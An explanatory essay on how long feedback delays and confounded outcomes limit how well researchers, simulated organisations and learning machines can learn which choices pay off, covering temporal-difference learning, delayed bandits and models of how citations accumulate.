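# Feedback delay and credit assignment in research careers, and whether AI learners face the same limit

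## What a researcher can learn from a choice, and when

Scientists choose most of what they work on before anyone can know whether the work will succeed. Finding out may take months or decades, and the result usually depends not only on the choice but also on luck, the quality of the work, and what other people invented in the meantime. The delay and the difficulty of isolating the effect of the choice both limit how good a scientist can become at choosing. Since around 1960, computer scientists have studied the same two problems in machines that learn from rewards.

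Suppose a chemist sets up her own laboratory and has money for one of two projects. She can improve the electrode of a common battery, using methods her group already knows, or she can look for a solid material to replace the battery's flammable liquid. She chooses the solid. In the first week a sample cracks, and by Friday she knows it was because she heated it too fast. After eight months a sample conducts well enough to publish, and the paper collects a few citations. She starts a second line of work in the fourth year and a third in the eighth. In the twelfth year a manufacturer puts her material into a battery that sells well, partly because an engineer elsewhere has found a cheap way to coat the material.

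The search for a solid material is her *research direction*, a line of work chosen over alternatives and pursued for months or years. The commercial success is its *verdict*, the later evidence that shows whether the direction paid off. The twelve years between the two are the *feedback delay*. If the verdict changes what she picks next, she has closed a *learning loop*, which consists of a choice, its verdict, and a later choice made differently because of that verdict. She made her choices in years four and eight before the verdict came, when she had only the good sample and the low citation count to go on. These are *early signals*, things measurable soon after a choice that people use in place of the later verdict.

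She also gets feedback only on the option she chose, so she never finds out what the electrode would have led to and can only guess.

### Which decision earned the credit

Suppose a researcher asks in year twelve what she did right. Perhaps she picked a good problem, or a mediocre one but hired an excellent student. Perhaps she was right to carry on in the third year when the tests went badly, or perhaps an engineer rescued the material with a coating. Working out which earlier decisions caused a success or failure is called *credit assignment*.

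Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence research, described the problem in 1961 when writing about game-playing machines. A game of chess ends in a plain win or loss, but "each ultimate success is associated with a vast number of internal decisions" (quoted in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). The simplest remedy is to divide the credit evenly, so that each of a million decisions gets a millionth. Minsky thought this worked only where the decisions contribute more or less independently, and that machines built that way could solve only weak problems.

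Minsky pointed to the failure of a machine that R. M. Friedberg had built in the late 1950s to learn to write computer programs. It generated 64 instructions at random, ran them on a small task such as combining two bits, and after each success raised the odds that the same instructions would appear again in the same places. The machine learned some extremely simple tasks, but it took roughly a thousand times as long as pure chance should have needed. Friedberg and his colleagues partly blamed a search that changed too little at each step. Minsky thought the credit had gone to the wrong unit. An instruction works as part of a group, so rewarding it individually teaches the machine very little. The chemist makes a similar mistake if she concludes that "solid materials are a good bet" when what succeeded was a solid material together with a particular coating and a particular student.

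Delay also makes it harder to tell which action led to a result. In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it, but the reward may arrive many steps after the action responsible. Richard Sutton's 1984 doctoral thesis, *Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this problem, and the field still calls it temporal credit assignment. Tavakoli's *On structural and temporal credit assignment in reinforcement learning* distinguishes it from structural credit assignment, which means working out which of the many components or internal decisions behind an action deserve credit for the outcome. The chemist faces both problems. She must decide whether her choice in year zero or her persistence in year three mattered more, and whether, in making the first choice, she was right about the problem or only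 about the class of material.

According to *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, feedback in most real decision problems is noisy and late and carries little information about causes, which makes it hard to tell a lucky outcome from the result of an informed decision. Such an outcome is a *confounded verdict*, meaning that it depends on both the choice and other causes whose effects are hard to separate. Waiting longer does not separate them, and may give more outside causes time to affect the outcome.

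### Learning before the verdict arrives

A learner can start learning before the outcome is known, and the best-known method for doing so also comes from Sutton. *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (Sutton, 1988) gives the example of a forecaster who estimates each day how likely it is to rain on the coming Saturday. Conventionally, she would wait until Saturday and then correct all the week's forecasts against the actual weather. With Sutton's method, she corrects each forecast against the next one. If she forecasts a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, she can already raise her estimate for days that look like Monday. If P_t is the forecast on day t and z is the outcome, the conventional correction is proportional to z − P_t. The simplest version of Sutton's is proportional to P_(t+1) − P_t, which she can compute after one day.

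An estimate of an outcome can sometimes be more useful to a learner than the outcome itself. Sutton illustrates this with a board game in which a player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to a loss 90% of the time. One day a new position leads to that bad one, but the player gets lucky and wins. A player who learns only from final results will count the new position as a winning one, because only a win has ever followed it. A player who learns from successive estimates will rate it as bad and will probably be right, because the estimate for the familiar position draws on many games, while the final result comes from a single lucky one.

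That advantage depends on someone having already played many games to the end to establish the 90%. If the chemist knows from decades of other people's batteries how often a good conductivity reading leads to a working product, she can learn a lot about her choice from her reading in month eight. If nobody has yet followed such materials from the bench to the market, she doesn't know how much the reading implies about the product and has to wait for the outcome. Sutton also limits his claim to problems in which partial evidence arrives along the way. He thinks most real prediction problems are like that, and gives elections and the economy as examples. Some research directions also produce informative results every few months, but others look much the same in year nine as in year two.

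### Quick loops, slow loops and taste

A chemist whose sample cracks can learn something from it within days. Much of a researcher's daily work gives similarly quick feedback. She fixes a bug, reads a graph, or tries a different temperature, and finds out within minutes or days whether it helped. People get good at such tasks fairly fast because they make hundreds of attempts in a year. Feedback on the choice of problem comes much more slowly, so a researcher can spend years becoming excellent at experiments while learning almost nothing about which ones are worth doing.

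Researchers call the ability to judge in advance which problems, ideas and experiments will turn out well *research taste*. Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of neural networks, uses "taste" a little more narrowly, for the ability to choose good problems. In *Research Taste Exercises* (2021), he explains that people develop it slowly because a proper test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on her taste each year. His account, which he calls a rough note, rests on his own experience and that of people he has mentored. But the central claim follows almost directly from the length of a typical project, so it needs little other evidence.

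Olah's remedy is to collect more feedback of lower quality. A researcher can write down her ideas, have a mentor she respects rate each from 1 to 10, and discuss the ones they disagree about. If an experiment takes a month and a mentor can rate ten ideas in an hour, the mentor's opinions arrive about 7,000 times as fast as the experiment's results. Guessing the mentor's ratings beforehand helps, because a wrong guess shows where the two of them see things differently. Olah also suggests watching what happens when other people try ideas she has had herself. If she has tens or hundreds of ideas for every one she pursues, this gives her many real results without her having to do the work, although they also depend on the other person's skill and luck.

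A mentor's rating arrives early, but it has the same weakness as the game player's 90% because it is only as reliable as the mentor's own past verdicts, and the mentor also learned from slow feedback. *Research Taste Exercises* reproduces a comment by Christian Szegedy, who says that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism by mentors he respected, and that most of his good work was on things everybody first dismissed. Olah sees a lot of truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, because people who ignored their mentors and failed are seldom asked for advice. Neither can settle this from memory. A mentor probably helps most with ideas similar to ones whose outcomes are already known, and least with unusual ideas, where a good choice would be most valuable.

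Olah also advises researchers to stop every year or two, list the most promising directions as if starting afresh, and ask whether they would still pick the current one. This guards against spending years on a problem out of habit. The chemist, though, would go through five or more of these reviews before she learns how her choice turned out, and she would have to base each one on early signals.

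### How many verdicts fit into a career

Suppose a researcher's career lasts T years. She starts r new directions a year, evenly spaced, and gets a verdict on each one D years after starting it. Verdicts on directions she starts in the last D years arrive after she retires, so she gets about r(T − D) verdicts during her career.

For learning, the number of verdicts she has when she makes each choice matters more. In year t she has r(t − D) verdicts, or none if t is smaller than D. The average over all the choices in her career is r(T − D)²/(2T). The table gives this average for a forty-year career with one new direction every four years, or ten choices in all. Its last column instead covers a researcher who waits for each verdict before starting anything new.

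| Feedback delay D | Verdicts before retirement | Average verdicts in hand at a choice | Loops for someone who waits each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 9.8 | 4.8 | 40 |
| 10 years | 7.5 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 20 years | 5 | 1.3 | 2 |

The rate r is an assumption. A theorist with short projects may start several directions a year, while someone who builds large instruments may start two in a lifetime. Doubling r doubles the values in the second and third columns.

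With a delay of ten years, a researcher makes her choices in years 0, 4 and 8 without any verdicts. She has one verdict when she chooses in year 12 and seven when she makes her last choice, in year 36. A longer delay reduces the average number of verdicts she has in hand faster than the total, because the verdicts that do arrive come late, when few choices remain for them to improve. Going from no delay to a delay of twenty years halves the total, from ten to five, but cuts the average to a quarter, from 5 to 1.25.

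A researcher who waits for each verdict before choosing again completes only about T/D loops. In a forty-year career, a one-year delay allows at most forty loops, and only if she can start a new direction every year. A twenty-year delay allows two, but only the first verdict can inform a later choice because the second arrives as she retires.

Almost all researchers run overlapping projects, which gives them more verdicts. A laboratory head who starts one direction every year, with a delay of twenty years, receives twenty verdicts before she retires and has an average of five available when she chooses a new direction. But the first still arrives in year twenty, when she has already started twenty directions, half of all she will ever start. If her judgement has a consistent fault, such as a preference for elegant problems that lead nowhere, she could have made the same mistake twenty times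 before the first verdict arrives.

Researchers get far more evidence if a "verdict" means learning whether an idea holds up when somebody tries it, which takes less time than learning whether the problem deserved a decade. Olah's few pieces of feedback a year are of this kind. If a researcher runs three such tests a year and each result takes four months, she gets about 119 results over forty years and has, on average, 59 of them when she makes a choice. On these figures she has about twenty times as much evidence about which ideas work as about which directions pay off after ten years, so it would not be surprising if a veteran had superb judgement about ideas and quite ordinary judgement about directions.

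The formula also overstates what a researcher can learn because it treats every verdict as unconfounded and equally informative, and assumes that she remembers what she was thinking ten years earlier. How well people learn from late results is a matter for experiment, but a small calculation illustrates the effect of confounding. Suppose a sound way of choosing directions succeeds six times in ten and a poor way four times in ten, and she initially considers it equally likely that she has either. With a ten-year delay, she has about three results to learn from when she makes an average choice. Even if all three are successes, she can be only 77% confident that her way is the sound one.

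This count includes only the verdicts on a researcher's own choices. She can partly get around the limit by studying the verdicts on other people's choices, through mentors, papers and the history of her field. An AI system might get around it in further ways. It could read far more of other people's results than any person can, and many copies of it could start directions at the same time, which would raise r. Its T need not be forty years either. The effect on D is less clear, because some of the delay comes from choosing a direction and doing the work, and the rest comes from waiting for outside events, such as a battery aging or a rival laboratory repeating the result.

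## Studies of learners whose results come late

The number of verdicts in a research career sets only an upper limit on what the researcher can learn from them. Most of the evidence on how much learners do learn from late results comes from simulated firms and from people managing them, not from scientists, and it is fairly discouraging. The mathematics of repeated choice is more hopeful. The conclusions differ largely because they are based on different assumptions about whether the learner can tell which choice produced which result.

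### A simulated organisation

In *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning*, Rahmandad (2008) simulated an organisation that takes one of three actions, numbered 0, 1 and 2, each period. Its payoff depends on the current action and the previous K actions, so K is the delay. Action 0 is like investing, action 2 is like harvesting, and action 1 is in between. A harvest yields the full payoff of 1 only if the organisation invested in each of the previous K periods, and yields nothing if it harvested in any of them.

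With K = 3, the best routine is to invest three times, harvest once and repeat, which gives an average reward of 1/4 per period. Always taking the middle action gives an average of only 1/16.

The same harvest can therefore yield a payoff of 1 or 0 depending on what came before it, so an organisation that recorded only the average payoff of each action would learn very little. It has to remember which earlier actions have yet to take effect, and estimate each action's value separately for every possible recent history. With three actions and a delay of K periods, there are 3^K histories and 3^(K+1) estimates, or 9 estimates at a delay of one period, 81 at three and 2,187 at six.

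The organisation picks its actions at random but favours those with higher estimated values. Suppose its last three actions were 0, 2 and 1, and it now values its options at 0.3, 0.7 and 2. It picks them with probabilities of 0.10, 0.23 and 0.67. If it picks the third, a harvest, it gets nothing, because it harvested two periods ago. If the best option from its new position has an estimated value of 3, and the organisation gives future value half weight, it moves its estimate for the harvest from 2 towards 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Like Sutton's weather forecaster, it uses each new estimate to correct the previous one, without waiting for a final outcome.

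Rahmandad measured how long such organisations took to settle on a routine. The time closely fits 10.766·e^(0.964K), where K is the delay, so each added unit of delay multiplies it by about 2.6. The theory predicts a factor of 3, and when Rahmandad tuned the learning settings separately for each delay, the factor was 2.8. Both K and the settling time count simulated periods, with one action in each, so the number of periods needed depends on how many further choices the organisation makes while it waits, not on how many months or years pass. A researcher who picks a direction every four years and waits twelve years for a verdict has K = 3. The formula gives her 194 periods, or almost 800 years. This isn't a realistic forecast, but it suggests that trial and error alone is hopeless at this pace when the results of different choices are mixed together.

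Delay also makes good strategies look bad at first. The three investments in the best routine produce no return by themselves, so an organisation that tries one or two of them and then does something else sees no benefit. *Effect of Delays on Complexity of Organizational Learning* gives this early undervaluing of intermediate steps as a second reason, besides the number of histories, why organisations settle for poor routines.

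The table shows how often the simulated organisations finished at the best performance level. "Ordinary learning" uses the settings that Rahmandad tuned for each delay. For the first 60% of each "long exploration" run, the organisations chose equally among the actions they had already tried, then began to favour the ones that looked best.

| Delay K | Histories to tell apart | Reached the best level, ordinary learning | Reached the best level, long exploration | Periods spent exploring |
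|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 76% | 95% | 90 |
| 2 | 9 | 30% | 97% | 270 |
| 4 | 81 | 2.5% | 96% | 2,400 |
| 6 | 729 | 1.3% | 84% | 14,400 |

The long-exploration runs also lasted longer overall, but extra time alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. Rahmandad ran ordinary learners for 40,000 periods at K = 4 and examined ten of them. All ten had settled into a repeating routine, and only one had found the best routine. The routines differed even though every organisation faced the same problem and learned in the same way. Each had reinforced whatever happened to work early on.

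Starting with partly correct beliefs barely helped. Organisations that began with random estimates took 1,830 periods to settle, those that began with an even mix of random and correct estimates took 1,712, and those that began with fully correct estimates took 343. If this carries over to people, a young researcher may gain less than she hopes from advice that is right about half of what matters.

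Research is easier than this simulation in one respect. A chemist usually knows which of her projects a paper came from, while the organisation sees a single stream of payoffs, each of which depends on its last K + 1 actions. The simulation fits her situation better when she asks about things that build up across projects, such as her group's skills, equipment and reputation.

### Getting the delay wrong

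A learner can also fail at a much simpler problem if she misjudges how long results take. In *Effects of Feedback Delay on Learning*, Rahmandad, Repenning and Sterman (2009) simulated managers who divide a fixed amount of staff time among three activities. The figures here come from their 2002 conference version, *Learning from Experience with Delayed Feedback*. If the activities get x, y and z units out of 100, the payoff is x^(1/2)·y^(1/3)·z^(1/6). The best split is 50, 33 and 17, and the payoff falls smoothly on every side of it, so there are no false peaks. A manager who picks a split at random and never changes it averages 74.5% of the best payoff.

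The study compared four ways a manager could learn how to divide her time among activities. In the crudest, she shifts time towards activities that have coincided with high payoffs. In the second, she makes small random changes and keeps the ones that help. In the third, she tracks which activities rise and fall with the payoff. In the most sophisticated, she already knows the form of the payoff equation and estimates only its exponents, by regression on all her past data. Without delay, the four methods reached between 94% and almost 100% of the best payoff within 240 periods.

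Rahmandad and colleagues then delayed the effect of the most valuable activity by up to 16 periods, while the managers still believed it acted at once. As the delay grew, all four did worse on average than the manager who picks at random and never learns. The most sophisticated one did worse even though she had the right equation, because she was fitting it to the wrong pairs of causes and effects. Many of the managers also stopped searching because they concluded that a poor split was the best they could get.

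In 3,000 further simulations with varied settings, each extra period of error about the delay lowered the regression manager's payoff by about 2.6 percentage points and the crudest manager's by about 0.7. The regression manager lost the most from this error but still did best on average.

All four find the best split when they know the true delay, so in this model the damage comes from misjudging the delay, not the delay itself. The simulated managers never question their assumption about the delay, as a sensible person might after years of odd results, and Rahmandad and colleagues left that kind of learning to later work. The fieldwork that prompted their model suggests that people don't always correct this mistake either. Factory managers who pressed their staff to work harder saw output rise immediately, while the breakdowns from neglected maintenance came later. The managers concluded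 that pressure worked and that their workers were lazy.

A researcher seldom knows how long a direction will take to produce results. If it needs twelve years and she expects five, she may conclude in year five that it has failed. If it succeeds in year twelve anyway, she may credit whatever she has been doing lately.

### Experiments with people

Rahmandad and Michael Shayne Gary had people run a simulated service firm in two experiments, reported in *Delays Impair Learning and Can Drive Convergence to Inefficient Strategies* (2023). A 2018 conference version, *Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance*, details an experiment with the general public. They recruited 859 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A third passed a strict test of attention and understanding, and 249 of those completed the experiment attentively.

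Each participant decided how much the firm paid its staff and how it organised their work. One reasonable strategy was to keep wages low and jobs simple. Another was to pay more and build up a capable workforce, which cost money at first but was 50% more profitable in the long run. Participants ran the firm four times, for 24 simulated quarters each time, and then named the strategy they thought best for the long term. The experimenters had randomly assigned them to short or long delays between decisions and consequences, and to profits with or without random noise.

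Longer delays pushed people's final choices towards low wages and simple jobs. In the regression on the performance of the chosen strategy, the coefficient for delay was −3,448 (standard error 1,007). In the regression on distance from the more profitable strategy, it was 0.191 (standard error 0.077). These coefficients are on the simulation's own scales, so they are hard to translate into everyday terms. Delay, noise, and background factors such as age and education together explained only 7% of the differences in performance and 4% of the differences in distance, so people differed mostly for other reasons.

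*Impact of Delays and Noise on Strategies and Performance* reports that most participants settled on the inferior strategy. Noise lowered performance only when delays were short. With long delays, most people may already have been learning so little that noise could not make their performance much worse.

In the final paper, long delays also drew experienced managers towards quick returns. Delay and uncertainty could also lead people to stay with the strategy they had favoured from the start, and the managers were more confident in their initial views. When the simulated firm didn't work as they expected, the managers did worse than the general participants.

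In some ways, these experiments made learning easier than it is in a research career. Participants in the 2018 experiment could run the same firm through the same six years four times, whereas a scientist can't repeat part of her career. But she has colleagues to argue with and years to think, and neither experiment tested how much that helps.

### When experience produces skill and when it produces confidence

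The managers' overconfidence fits older work on expert judgement. Daniel Kahneman, known for his research on biases, and Gary Klein, who studied how fire commanders make good decisions under pressure, spent years trying to settle when to trust an expert's intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain stable links between cues the expert can notice and what happens later, and the expert must have had a chance to learn those links through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They thought that experienced nurses and firefighters often meet both conditions, and that stock pickers and long-range political forecasters generally don't.

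Much laboratory work meets both conditions. A chemist who overheats a sample sees the crack within days, and the same heating will crack the next sample. Her choice of research direction meets the second condition poorly, because the results come late and are confounded by other factors. It may also fall short on the first, since the features of a promising problem in one decade may not mark one in the next. Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals can be skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, without knowing where the boundary lies. Success in the laboratory could easily lead the chemist to trust her judgement about directions more than she should.

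They warned that an expert's confidence is poor evidence that she is right. Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth had explained in *Confidence in Judgment* (1978) how confidence can grow without skill. Someone who selects people or projects normally sees how the accepted ones turn out, but not how the rejected ones would have done. Acceptance itself often brings money and attention that make success more likely. People also tend to remember how many successes they have had without comparing their success rate with what chance would give.

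Suppose a laboratory head who cannot tell good projects from bad chooses 20 of 100 proposed projects. If 60% of all the projects would succeed with ordinary support, and her group's help raises this to 75%, she sees 15 successes and 5 failures. Her judgement looks excellent, and nothing in her experience will contradict that, because she never works on the other 80 projects. More years of the same feedback would give her more successes to remember without making her better at choosing.

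Delay makes this worse. With quick results, a researcher could at least try a few projects she would normally reject and see how they did. Few people will run such tests if each one takes ten years.

### Why delay can cost very little in theory

Mathematicians study a simplified version of this problem, called a bandit problem after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and sees only the payoff of the option she chose. Her *regret* is the total payoff she would have received by always choosing the best option, minus the total she received.

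Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay adds to regret when each option pays out at random around a fixed average. If an opponent can set the payoffs in any way each round, delay multiplies the regret.

For the first case, suppose a learner chooses between two options that succeed 60% and 40% of the time, and sees each result ten choices late. She makes her first ten choices without any results to guide her. Each time she picks the worse option she loses 0.2 of a success on average, so over those ten choices she loses at most two successes on average. After that, one result arrives for every choice she makes, as it would without the delay. Over 1,000 choices the better option yields about 600 successes, so a loss of two hardly matters. But a researcher who makes only ten choices in her career makes all of them without seeing a result,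 and can lose up to a third of the six successes she could have expected from the better option.

For the second case, Joulani and colleagues run several copies of a learner in turn. With a delay of nine rounds they use ten copies. The first copy decides in rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on, so it has its last result before it chooses again. The copies don't share what they learn, so each learns from only a tenth of the rounds. Suppose a learner without delay has a regret of roughly √n over n rounds. Over 1,000 rounds its regret is about 32, while ten copies with 100 rounds each have a total regret of about 10 × √100 = 100.

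Weinberger and Ordentlich had already shown that no method beats this in the worst case when the learner eventually learns every option's payoff. The opponent only has to change the payoffs every ten rounds for each result to be out of date when it arrives. Joulani and colleagues didn't know whether the same limit holds for a learner who sees only the payoff of the option she chose. Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, later reached a similar result for tasks with many steps. With full information about costs, their method's regret grows as the square root of a total, the number of attempts plus all the delays. For 1,000 attempts with a delay of nine each, that is √(1,000 + 9,000), or 100 again.

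Delay does less harm still if the learner can run many trials while she waits. In a batched bandit problem, she divides her trials into a few rounds and sees the results of each round only when it ends. Clinical trials work like this, because doctors treat a whole group of patients before they design the next trial. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, solved the case of two options, and Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended the result to any number of options.

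In Gao and colleagues' method, the learner tries every remaining option equally often in each round except the last. At the end of each of these rounds, she drops the options that trail the leader by more than chance would plausibly explain. She spends the last round entirely on the leader. With T trials and M rounds, the worst-case regret grows roughly as T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M))). For a million trials, leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, this gives 1,000,000 for one round, 10,000 for two, about 2,700 for three and about 1,600 for four. A learner who sees each result immediately gets 1,000, so four rounds give most of the benefit of immediate results.

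*Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a related result for problems in which the options differ by fixed amounts. In these problems, a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of T, far fewer than T, is enough to bring the learner's regret within a constant factor of what is achievable with immediate results.

Suppose there are two kinds of research project, one of which succeeds 60% of the time and the other 40%, and that every result takes ten years. A researcher who runs one project of each kind per decade has three results of each kind after thirty years. If she then chooses the kind with more successes, tossing a coin if they are tied, she picks the better kind 68% of the time. A field that runs a hundred projects of each kind in parallel picks the better one more than 99% of the time after a single decade. Both wait ten years for every result, so the field does better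 only because it runs more trials in each round. A field can do this because it has many laboratories, and AI agents might also be able to run many trials at once.

### What research does to these assumptions

The hopeful results assume that the learner can choose the same option again. A gambler can play the same slot machine many times, but once a chemist has found a good solid material for batteries, nobody needs to find it again. To learn from the verdict, she must treat it as one trial of a broader category, such as "solid materials" or "problems that engineers complain about". She has to choose that category herself, and if she chooses badly, she will learn little about her next choice even from a hundred verdicts. This is Minsky's problem of giving credit to the wrong unit, which bandit theorists avoid by specifying the options in advance.

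The theorems of Joulani and colleagues also assume that every result is labelled with the choice it belongs to. Rahmandad's organisation has no labels and must work out how its recent actions combined, which explains much of the difference between the two accounts. Research falls in between, because a paper can be traced to its project but a laboratory's reputation or a student's career reflects many projects.

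The rewards for research choices also change over time. Feedback that arrives this year is about a choice made under the methods, prices and competition of perhaps ten years ago. Nobody sets the rewards to thwart the researcher, so the multiplying effect of delay is a worst case for her, but competition can bring her closer to it. When a research direction visibly succeeds, many other groups take it up, and the next person to choose it gains less.

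Rahmandad tested a sudden change of this kind. He let 1,000 simulated organisations learn for 2,000 periods with a delay of four periods, changed the payoffs at random, and let them continue for another 2,000. They did worse under the new payoffs than under the old. Organisations did no better if they noticed the change and went back to exploring as freely as a new organisation, because their old estimates soon guided the search again.

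Even the example with a hundred parallel projects is too optimistic, because the calculation treats their successes as independent. Laboratories working on the same kind of project use the same instruments and depend on the same outside inventions, so they tend to succeed or fail together. If the results of any two projects of the same kind have a correlation of 0.1, a hundred of them provide about as much information as nine independent ones (100 divided by 1 + 99 × 0.1). The field's chance of picking the better kind after ten years then drops from more than 99% to about 81%. Adding laboratories hardly helps, because at that correlation even an unlimited number of them would provide only as much information as ten independent projects.

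## An ordinary physics paper: how long before its citations mean anything

A researcher's first public feedback on a direction usually comes from citations. Committees use citation counts when they decide on grants, awards and sometimes salaries, often within a few years of publication, when the count is only an early signal. After thirty years the count has mostly settled, and few papers ever get a better assessment. But it is still confounded, because journals, famous authors and fashion also attract citations.

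### From submission to the first citations

Journals are slow to publish papers, which delays when others can read and cite them. Bo-Christer Björk and David Solomon sampled 2,700 papers from 135 journals for *The publishing delay in scholarly peer-reviewed journals* (2013). The average time from submission to publication was nine months in chemistry and eighteen in business and economics. These averages count from when the publishing journal received the manuscript, so they leave out any months lost to rejections by other journals.

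Physicists can avoid much of this wait. Since 1991 they have posted preprints online, which are versions of papers that have not yet passed a journal's review. *The Science of Impact*, a draft from a book by Dashun Wang and Albert-László Barabási, describes preprints as the norm in several disciplines. People can read a preprint the day its author finishes it. But a physicist who decides that day to build on it still has to do her own work and write her own paper before she can cite it, so preprints save months in a process that takes years.

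According to *The Science of Impact*, the average paper's yearly citations peak two or three years after publication, and most of its citations arrive within the first five. But individual papers vary far too much for a committee to wait five years and trust the count.

### A formula for one paper's citations

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, looked for a common pattern behind this variety. They used 463,348 papers from *Physical Review*, the main family of American physics journals, and assumed that three things determine how fast a paper gathers citations. Papers that already have many citations attract more, because more people come across them. Every paper ages as later work absorbs its ideas. Papers also differ in *fitness*, meaning how strongly other scientists respond to them.

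If c is the number of citations so far, the model multiplies the three together:

growth in c per unit of time = λ × P(t) × (m + c)

Here λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers, and P(t) is an ageing curve that rises and then falls. The constant m is the average number of references in a paper, which Wang and colleagues set at 30. It also gives a new paper something to start from, since a paper with no citations would otherwise never get any. Solving the equation gives the total after time t:

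c(t) = m × (e^(λΦ(x)) − 1), where x = (ln t − μ)/σ

The function Φ rises from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the ageing curve has passed. A larger μ delays attention, and a larger σ spreads it over a longer period. As t grows, Φ approaches 1, so the lifetime total is m(e^λ − 1), which depends only on the paper's fitness, λ, and not on how quickly the citations come. A paper with λ = 1 ends up with about 52 citations.

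Wang and colleagues found that λ = 2.87, μ = 7.38 and σ = 1.2 best fitted one *Physical Review* paper. They call e^μ the paper's impact time. Here it is about 1,600, so the unit must be days (about 4.4 years) rather than years. The second column of the table shows what the formula gives for this paper. The third column is for an invented paper with lower fitness (λ = 1.5) that attracts attention sooner (μ = 6.62, an impact time of about two years).

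| Years since publication | Fitted paper | Invented paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 15 |
| 2 | 33 | 33 |
| 5 | 113 | 65 |
| 10 | 231 | 87 |
| 30 | 422 | 102 |
| Lifetime total | 499 | 104 |

The invented paper has more citations after one year, but the two papers are level after two. A committee that looked only at the two-year counts would have no reason to prefer either, although one paper will collect almost five times as many citations as the other. The gap is obvious by year five.

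The fitted paper's citations build up in an ordinary way, but it gets more of them than most papers, which get few. At its impact time of 4.4 years, it has only 96 citations, or 19% of its lifetime total, although Wang and colleagues describe impact time as the characteristic time a paper takes to collect the bulk of its citations. It takes about eleven years to reach half. A physicist who starts a new direction every four years would have started two more by then.

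A journal's impact factor, the average number of citations its papers collect within about two years, can also mislead because it depends on how quickly citations arrive. Between 1998 and the mid-2000s, the impact factor of the biology journal *Cell* fell from 38.7 to around 30, while that of the *New England Journal of Medicine* rose from 28.7 to 50. Yet Wang and colleagues estimate that the lifetime citations of a typical *Cell* paper rose from 366 to 573 between 1996 and the mid-2000s. Its impact time also grew, from 2.4 to 4 years, so fewer of those citations arrived in time to count toward the impact factor. Judged by impact factor alone, the editors of *Cell* would have seemed to be choosing worse papers.

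### Forecasting the next twenty-five years

Fitting a curve to a complete citation record is much easier than predicting the record from its early years. To test their model's predictions, Wang and colleagues took 4,492 *Physical Review* papers from the 1960s that had at least 10 citations within five years. They fitted the formula to the early part of each record and forecast how many citations each paper would have thirty years after publication. Only 6.5% of the papers were more than two standard deviations from the forecast. The main text says they used five years of early citations, but a figure caption says ten, so it is unclear how soon after publication such a forecast is possible.

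If the errors followed a bell curve, about 5% of papers would fall outside such a range, so the model's uncertainty estimates were roughly right. The forecasts may still have been imprecise, because a wide enough range will contain almost any outcome. Three older growth curves did much worse, with forecasts at least two standard deviations too low for more than half the papers.

The same study found that early and late citation counts go together for most papers, but that this link breaks down among those most cited in the long run. Papers with 400 or more citations after thirty years had collected far fewer in their first two years than their later success would suggest. The model also cannot predict what Wang and colleagues call "second acts". When physicists discovered high-temperature superconductivity in the 1980s, older papers on superconductivity gained a burst of new citations. No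 one could have predicted this from those papers' early records, and it made their authors' choices look better because of someone else's discovery.

Jian Wang, Yajun Mei and Diana Hicks challenged the forecasts in *Comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014). They repeated the analysis and reported absurd estimates for 14.75% of papers, with λ above 10 and μ above 5. In the formula, a λ of 10 gives a lifetime total of about 660,000 citations, and a μ of 5 gives an impact time of 148 years, since time is evidently measured in years here. They found that the model did worse overall than using a paper's short-term citation count to forecast its long-term count.

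In *Response to comment on "Quantifying long-term scientific impact"* (2014), the model's three creators blamed overfitting, in which a fit follows the noise in a short record. They argued that standard methods prevent it and that their model beats the simple forecast even without those methods. *Modeling and Predicting Popularity Dynamics via Reinforced Poisson Processes* (2014), by the same three researchers and Hua-Wei Shen, shows how the problem arises. Its best estimate of a paper's fitness is n/X, where n is the number of citations so far and X measures how much opportunity the paper has had to attract them. Sometimes the fit puts the peak of a paper's attention far in the future, which implies that the paper has had almost no opportunity yet. X is then tiny, and the estimated fitness is enormous.

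They correct this by starting from what is known about papers in general. The estimate becomes (α + n)/(β + X), where α and β come from the whole collection of papers. For a paper with 12 citations and X = 1, the first estimate gives a fitness of 12, and the lifetime formula then gives 4.9 million citations. With α = 6 and β = 4, values chosen here only for illustration, the fitness is 3.6 and the lifetime total is about 1,070.

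Shen and colleagues tested both versions of the model on three sets of physics papers from the 1960s, 1970s and 1980s, almost 9,000 in all. They gave the models ten years of citations and used them to forecast up to twenty more. The original version did well on most papers but made very large errors on a handful. The corrected version beat the original and two other methods on all three sets. Wang, Mei and Hicks had therefore found a real fault, but the citation records of other papers can largely correct it. Sutton's board-game player relied on earlier games in the same way.

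### Four kinds of citation history

In *Long-term Scientific Impact Revisited*, Reia and Fontanari (2021) tracked citations over fifty years for 4,669 papers published in American Physical Society journals between 1960 and 1968. For each paper, they plotted the fraction of its fifty-year citation total reached by each year. They then used a computer to sort the curves into four classes by shape, regardless of how many citations each paper had.

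The last column of the table is a rough calculation from the column before it. It shows how many citations a paper would have after fifty years if it had ten after two years and followed the average curve for its class.

| Shape of the curve | Papers | Share of fifty-year citations received in the first two years | Fifty-year total if it has 10 at year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early burst | 1,686 | more than 50% | fewer than 20 |
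| Fast | 1,654 | about 24% | about 42 |
| Gradual | 955 | 14% | about 71 |
| Slow rise | 374 | 7% | about 143 |

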